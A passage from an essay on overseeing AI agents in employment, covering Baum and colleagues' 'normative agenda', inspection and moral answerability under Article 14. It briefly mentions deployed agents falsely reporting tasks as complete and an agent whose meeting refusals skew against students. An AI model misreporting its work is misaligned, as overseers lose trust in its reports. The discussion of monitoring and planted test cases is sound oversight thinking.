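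Gardhouse and colleagues propose regulating the tools and permissions available to agents, giving authorities a continuous view of how agents behave, and drawing on contract, liability and financial law. They also want more expertise in the Commission's AI Office, which had about 125 staff in late 2025. These proposals fit the problem, but they are addressed to legislators and regulators and give little guidance to employers that want to run an agent soon and need to know what their own staff should do.

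### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum and colleagues address that employer more directly. They propose that the person responsible for an agent exercise much of her control before it acts, by writing a "normative agenda". After the agent has worked for a while, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. For an agent that searches for job candidates overnight, the agenda might contain the following.

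- Purposes: find 30 suitable people for the warehouse job.
- Limits on authority: use professional networks but not private photographs, and contact nobody.
- Considerations to weigh: don't treat a career gap as a fault.
- Triggers for handing over: stop and ask a recruiter when a profile mentions a disability.

Their own example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a research group's leader. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising them but never wrote that down. She can see the problem only by reviewing the whole week's refusals, and can then change the agenda.

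They set three requirements for the technology. The agenda must be expressible as reasons that can outweigh one another, since a closed list of rules can't cover every case. The leader must be able to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda over many actions. Her revisions must take effect reliably and soon.

Their account of responsibility is stricter than the usual one. If the agent harms someone in a way that the leader's role obliged her to guard against, she owes that person an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, which they call strict moral answerability. Whether she also deserves blame depends on whether she can justify or excuse the harm. If her agenda was sound and the software failed to follow it, the software's provider must answer. The Vatican's dicasteries likewise hold people responsible for the power they delegate, but they distinguish less clearly between owing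 an answer and deserving blame.

Baum and colleagues discuss several objections to their account. An organisation could write agendas and hold inspections for show. They reply that their requirements make this easier to recognise, though they don't prevent it. Regular inspection also takes considerable time and attention, so an employer that treats it as optional will probably not get it. Their account of responsibility covers one person in charge of one or more agents. It doesn't yet cover several people who share control, an institution in charge, or agents that negotiate with each other, although shared control is common in companies.

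The triggers for handing over also depend on foresight, as an automatic kill switch does. A recruiter who didn't think of pregnancy when she wrote the agenda will have no trigger for it. Inspection relies partly on the agent's own records and its explanations of its choices, which may be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported a task as complete when it wasn't. A person who reads a fluent justification is also exposed to automation bias. Baum and colleagues match their requirements to four of the five abilities in Article 14 but leave out the one about remaining aware of that bias. An employer could reduce the risk by having a separate system log the agent's actions, and by planting test cases here too. It could create a fictional candidate who mentions a disability and see whether the agent stops, or add a week of skewed results to the records and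 see whether the recruiter notices.

Inspection also comes too late for some of the people affected. The student who lost a week's supervision can get another appointment, but a job applicant whom an agent turned down may find the job filled before anyone inspects the decision.

Baum and colleagues concede that current agents probably don't meet their requirements, and conclude that organisations should put off using them for high-risk purposes until they do. They leave open whether Article 14 would also forbid such uses, since that depends on the risks in each case. An employer that agreed with them could still let an agent find candidates and draft messages overnight, if a recruiter read each message before it went out and nobody treated the candidates the agent left out as rejected.
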